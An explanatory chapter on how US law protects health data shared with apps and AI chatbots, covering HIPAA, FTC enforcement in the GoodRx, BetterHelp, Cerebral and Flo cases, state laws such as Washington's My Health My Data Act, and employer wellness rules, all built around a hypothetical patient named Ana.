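HHS (2016) published scenarios to help app developers work out whether they are business associates, the contractors that HIPAA binds. One scenario, which Medical Economics quotes, closely matches Ana's programme. A provider hires a developer for health counselling, messaging and monitoring of food and exercise, and the patient's answers flow into the provider's record. HHS treats this developer as a business associate.

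The clinic must have a written agreement with the contractor before it shares any patient information. The agreement limits how the contractor can use the data and requires the contractor to protect them, report breaches and bind its subcontractors to the same terms. HHS can also penalise the contractor directly. If the chatbot ran on a commercial messaging service, as CoachAI ran on Telegram, the messaging company would probably need an agreement too, because it stores the messages rather than only carrying them.

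Compliance depends on the product as well as the supplier. According to IntuitionLabs' *Is ChatGPT HIPAA Compliant?*, OpenAI will sign such an agreement for six products, including ChatGPT for Healthcare and a version of its programming interface with modified data retention, but not for the consumer service. A coach who pasted Ana's record into a personal ChatGPT account to save time would put the clinic in breach.

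An agreement can also allow the contractor to combine several clinics' records for analyses that serve those clinics. This helps clinics study small groups of patients, because clinics generally can't exchange records for operations unless both have a relationship with the patient. For example, ten clinics with ten kidney patients each could learn from all 100 through a shared contractor without needing the patients to sign anything.

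The contractor can't simply use identifiable records to build a product for other customers. But if the agreement lets it de-identify the records, HIPAA doesn't restrict what it does with the result. The clinic should read the de-identification clause closely, because a record can pass Safe Harbor and still include a detail, such as "night-shift baker", that could help identify the patient.

### When Ana uploads her own record

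Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, warned in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026) that sharing medical records with AI can expose patients to new risks. Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen (2026) include privacy violations and discrimination among these risks in *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot*.

According to HHS, HIPAA stops protecting health information once an app receives it at the patient's direction, unless the app's maker is a covered organisation or a business associate. MobiHealthNews' *HHS adds more guidance for health app developers navigating HIPAA* describes one of the 2016 scenarios, which is nearly Ana's case. A woman with a chronic condition downloads data from her doctor's portal and uploads them to an app. The developer is not a business associate, because no provider hired it.

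A direct connection between the hospital's system and the app does not change this. Haynes Boone's *OCR HIPAA Guidance for Mobile Health Developers* explains that a technical agreement between them is not enough if its purpose is to give the consumer the access she asked for.

HIPAA still covers the clinic's original record, so only the copy that Ana uploaded loses protection. HIPAA also continues to apply if she chooses an app that the clinic uses to provide care, and the clinic may then be liable for the app's leaks, as Fierce Healthcare's *HHS guidance clarifies HIPAA liability with use of 3rd-party health apps* reported. Ana could type the same question into two OpenAI products and have HIPAA's protection in only one of them.

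A doctor can advise a patient against uploading her health records but generally can't prevent it, because federal law penalises "information blocking", which means unreasonably obstructing access to electronic health information. Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* counted more than 1,600 information-blocking complaints by February 2026, including some from patients and companies. Congress wanted patients to be able to move their records easily, and the loss of HIPAA protection is a side effect.

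People disagree about how much protection health data keeps once HIPAA no longer covers it. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, calls the loss dangerous. In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), she said that ChatGPT is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises" and can change its terms at any time. b.well argues in *The Higher Floor* that data can leave HIPAA's jurisdiction without ending up weakly protected. b.well has an interest in the answer because it supplies the link between ChatGPT and US healthcare providers. But Geoghegan's statement leaves out that a federal agency can enforce a company's promises and that some states impose further duties.

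### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A privacy promise is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC also limits how a company can change its terms. In a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading programmes, the FTC treated it as unfair to apply a looser privacy policy to data the company had already collected. If OpenAI applied its narrower training promise of November 2026 to chats from July, the FTC could ask whether users had agreed to the change.

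The FTC generally can't impose a fine for a first deceptive promise. But it can seek one under its Health Breach Notification Rule, which it issued in 2009 and strengthened in 2024. The rule covers electronic health records that can draw information from several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. ChatGPT's health feature appears to fit, because it can combine hospital records with data from Apple Health. Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch Health Focused Version of Consumer LLMs* says only that the rule may apply to such tools.

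Under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, a breach includes a company sharing health data without authorisation, as well as hackers stealing it. The company has to notify the people affected and the FTC, normally within 60 days if the breach affects at least 500 people. Each violation can carry a civil penalty of more than $50,000.

### GoodRx, BetterHelp and Cerebral

In 2023, GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, became the first company to pay a penalty under the Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule. It paid $1.5 million. GoodRx had told users that it would not share their health information with advertisers. But in August 2019 it made lists of users who had bought particular medicines, such as blood pressure drugs, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them health advertisements. The order bans GoodRx from sharing health data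 for advertising and requires it to ask the recipients to delete the data they had received.

In the BetterHelp case, also from 2023, people who wanted online therapy filled in an intake questionnaire about matters such as depression and medication, and the company promised to keep their answers private. It then gave Facebook the email addresses of customers, disclosed that they had been in therapy, and had Facebook find similar people to advertise to. This is the same idea as nearest-neighbour matching, but used to sell a service rather than recommend care. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for refunds and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising.

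Cerebral, another mental health service, sent information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok through tracking tools on its website and apps. It also mailed cards without envelopes to more than 6,000 patients, with wording that could reveal their treatment. In 2024 it agreed to pay about $5.1 million in refunds over its cancellation practices. It also agreed to a $10 million penalty, but had to pay only $2 million because it could not afford the rest. The FTC order bans it from using health information for most advertising. Cerebral had already reported the tracking to HHS as a HIPAA breach, so a company that provides care may have to answer to both the FTC and HHS.

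In these orders, the FTC objected to companies sharing data in ways that contradicted what they had told their users. None of the orders forbids grouping people by their health. If GoodRx had sorted customers by medicine only to improve its own suggestions, and its policy had said so, the FTC would have had a much weaker case.

Some businesses sort people by health without having promised them anything. *A Health Privacy ‘Check-Up’* (Geoghegan and Winters, 2025) reports that data brokers sell lists with labels such as "diabetes" and "high blood pressure", and that a phone's location can show that its owner visits a dialysis centre. A broker could therefore put a kidney patient on such a list without seeing her medical record, and HIPAA would not apply.

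### The Flo Health litigation

The period-tracking app Flo was the subject of a federal settlement and a private lawsuit, which had very different results. The company settled with the FTC in 2021 over sharing users' data. It paid no fine but had to tell users about the past sharing and get their permission before sharing more, according to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*.

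Users also sued Flo and the companies that received the data. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), every new user between 2016 and 2019 had to complete a survey that began by asking whether she wanted to get pregnant or only to track her cycle. Each time she tapped "Next", Meta code that Flo had installed sent Meta a record of the step, along with identifiers that could link it to her Facebook profile.

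The record showed only whether the user had known the answers to questions about her cycle. But Flo's app also sent Meta her age, her goal and data it had inferred, such as whether she was past her fertile days.

The judge doubted that California's medical confidentiality law applied. During the trial, he told the users that they seemed to have "an insurmountable problem" because the evidence did not fit the law's definitions of a patient, a healthcare provider or medical information. Flo then settled. The claim against Meta relied on a 1967 law against recording confidential conversations, and on August 1, 2025, the jury unanimously found Meta liable. California had extended its medical confidentiality law to reproductive-health apps in January 2024, years after the events in the case.

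Google agreed to pay $48 million, Flo $8 million and the analytics company Flurry $3.5 million, all without admitting wrongdoing. On October 29, 2026, the judge said he would give the settlements final approval, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026) put the class at roughly 12 million people. The total comes to about $5 per member before lawyers' fees, but only people who filed a claim will be paid, and Californians will get double.

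Meta could owe far more, possibly $8 billion. The California users want $5,000 each, and Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reported that there could be 1.6 million of them. At a hearing in September 2025, the judge favoured their plan for the claims but did not rule, and Meta was preparing an appeal. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlements*, sent to users in 2026, still told them to expect information about any money from Meta later.

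Many clinics have put similar code on their own websites, so they have reason to follow these cases. In November 2026 a federal judge in California let four classes of Facebook users proceed against Meta over tracking tools on healthcare providers' sites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. If the page where Ana enrolled in the coaching programme contained such a tool, Meta could learn of her interest in the programme before she answered any questions.

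### Washington's My Health My Data Act

In 2023, Washington State passed the best-known law on health data outside HIPAA, and its main duties took effect in March 2024. The law protects data that identify a person's past, present or future health status, and it expressly covers facts that a company derives from other information by means "including algorithms or machine learning".

Suppose Ana moves to Seattle and shops with a grocery app. Her receipts are not necessarily health data under the Act, but if the app works out from them that she probably has kidney disease, that conclusion is health data. The European test can apply earlier, because data can count as health data if somebody could deduce an illness from them, even if nobody has done so.

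A company needs a person's consent to collect their health data, unless the data are necessary for a service the person has requested. Sharing the data requires separate consent, with the same exception. A consumer chatbot could therefore use Ana's potassium reading to answer her question about lunch, but the company would probably need her consent to keep the reading and use it to advise other people. To sell her data, the company needs her signed authorisation, which expires after a year. She can also require the company to give her a list of the recipients, delete her data and tell the recipients to delete them too.

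The Act lets individuals sue, which most state privacy laws do not. Ana would have to show harm to her "business or property", so distress at the exposure would not be enough. The Act does not cover information that HIPAA protects or people acting as employees, so it would apply to her upload to a chatbot but not to the record at her clinic or a file at the bakery.

### Other states

About twenty states have general privacy laws in force, and most require consent before a company uses sensitive health data. Their definitions and remedies differ:

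| State | Health data covered | Main rule | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Data that identify health status, including inferences | Consent, unless a requested service needs the data | Yes, for harm to business or property |
| Nevada | Data that a company uses to identify health status | Much like Washington's | No |
| Maryland | Data that a company uses to identify health status | Only what a requested service strictly needs, and no sale | Not under the privacy law |
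| Virginia | Reproductive and sexual health data | Consent | Yes |
| California | Health data and inferences, with a separate law on medical information | Right to limit use, and authorisation to disclose medical information | For data breaches and leaks of medical information |

Nevada and Maryland define health data by what the company does with them, an approach the EU's Court of Justice rejected in the Meta case. If Ana tells a recipe app in Baltimore about her kidneys and the app ignores the remark, the remark may not count as health data under Maryland law. Once the definition applies, Maryland is stricter, because a company can't get around the limit by asking for consent. Nobody therefore has to judge whether Ana read the consent form. Geoghegan and Winters recommend Maryland's limit as a model.

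States can also enforce general consumer law. In October 2026, a New Mexico case over Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal ended in a $25 billion penalty for Meta, which plans to appeal. Jurors had found more than 43 million violations, according to Compton (2026) in *Meta ordered to pay $25B after jury finds it misled users*. A state could bring a similar case against a health app that misled its users, though the Meta case was not about health.

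Illinois, where Ana lives, has no equivalent of Washington's Act. If she uploads her record to a chatbot there, her privacy depends mainly on the FTC and on what the company has promised.

### What the bakery can ask and learn

HIPAA does not apply to the bakery's personnel files, or even to a hospital's employment records about its own staff. But the clinic needs Ana's authorisation to send the bakery her label with her name attached. If the bakery offers the coaching through a company health plan, HIPAA covers the plan, which can give the bakery analyses that don't disclose patients' information.

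The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act fill part of the gap. Both apply to employers with at least 15 staff, which includes the bakery, with 20 on the night shift alone. A wellness programme that asks about health must be voluntary, and the employer can generally receive only combined results that don't identify anyone. The employer also can't require staff to agree to the sale of their medical information in order to join. The disability rules have had no fixed limit on rewards for taking part since 2019, after a federal court struck down the earlier limit, so it is unclear how valuable a gym pass can be before the programme stops being voluntary.

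The law counts relatives' illnesses as genetic information, so when the chatbot asks whether Ana's mother has diabetes, the employer-backed programme needs Ana's written permission and can't reward her for answering. Illinois has its own genetic privacy law, which lets people sue for at least $2,500 per violation.

In Chicago, the disability law may protect Nuno, who never joined the programme, better than data protection law would in Lisbon, because it also covers people whom an employer wrongly believes to have an impairment. If his manager refuses him training because the programme's totals suggest that night workers are ill, he may have a claim even if he is healthy. He would still have to prove why the manager refused, and he has no general right in Illinois to see the "sick-leave risk" note.

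### One federal standard or stronger state rules

Congress has considered bills to protect health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. Senator Bill Cassidy's Health Information Privacy Reform Act, introduced in November 2025, would extend rules like HIPAA's to health data held by apps and makers of wearable devices. The My Body, My Data Act, which Representative Sara Jacobs reintroduced in 2025, would restrict companies to the reproductive and sexual health data they need for a requested service, and would let individuals sue. Both bills went to committee, and neither has become law. Both will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A broader 2024 bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, would have replaced much of state privacy law but stalled in the House.

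Supporters of a single standard argue that Ana's protection should not change when she moves from Chicago to Seattle. A company would also need only one consent process, which matters most to small firms that can't pay lawyers in every state. The patchwork also hurts patients, because few of them can work out which of several laws covers an upload.

The argument for keeping state rules is that they have often achieved more than federal ones. The FTC's settlement with Flo included no fine, while a 1967 California law led to a verdict that could cost Meta billions. Washington and Maryland adopted limits that Congress has not. A single federal rule could also fail nationwide. EPIC's *Beyond HIPAA* (2026) raises the possibility that one district judge could undo the privacy rules that have protected medical records for decades.

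The Flo case also gives companies a reason to want uniform rules, because $5,000 per user looks high for a record that sometimes showed only that she knew the date of her last period. But Congress could limit damages without overriding the stricter state laws.

HIPAA sets a national minimum for privacy and lets states protect patients more strictly, an arrangement clinics have worked under since 2003. The same compromise for apps and chatbots would give people in Illinois new rights without taking any away from people in Washington State. But companies want uniform rules, and disagreement over whether states may set stricter ones has helped stall broader privacy bills.
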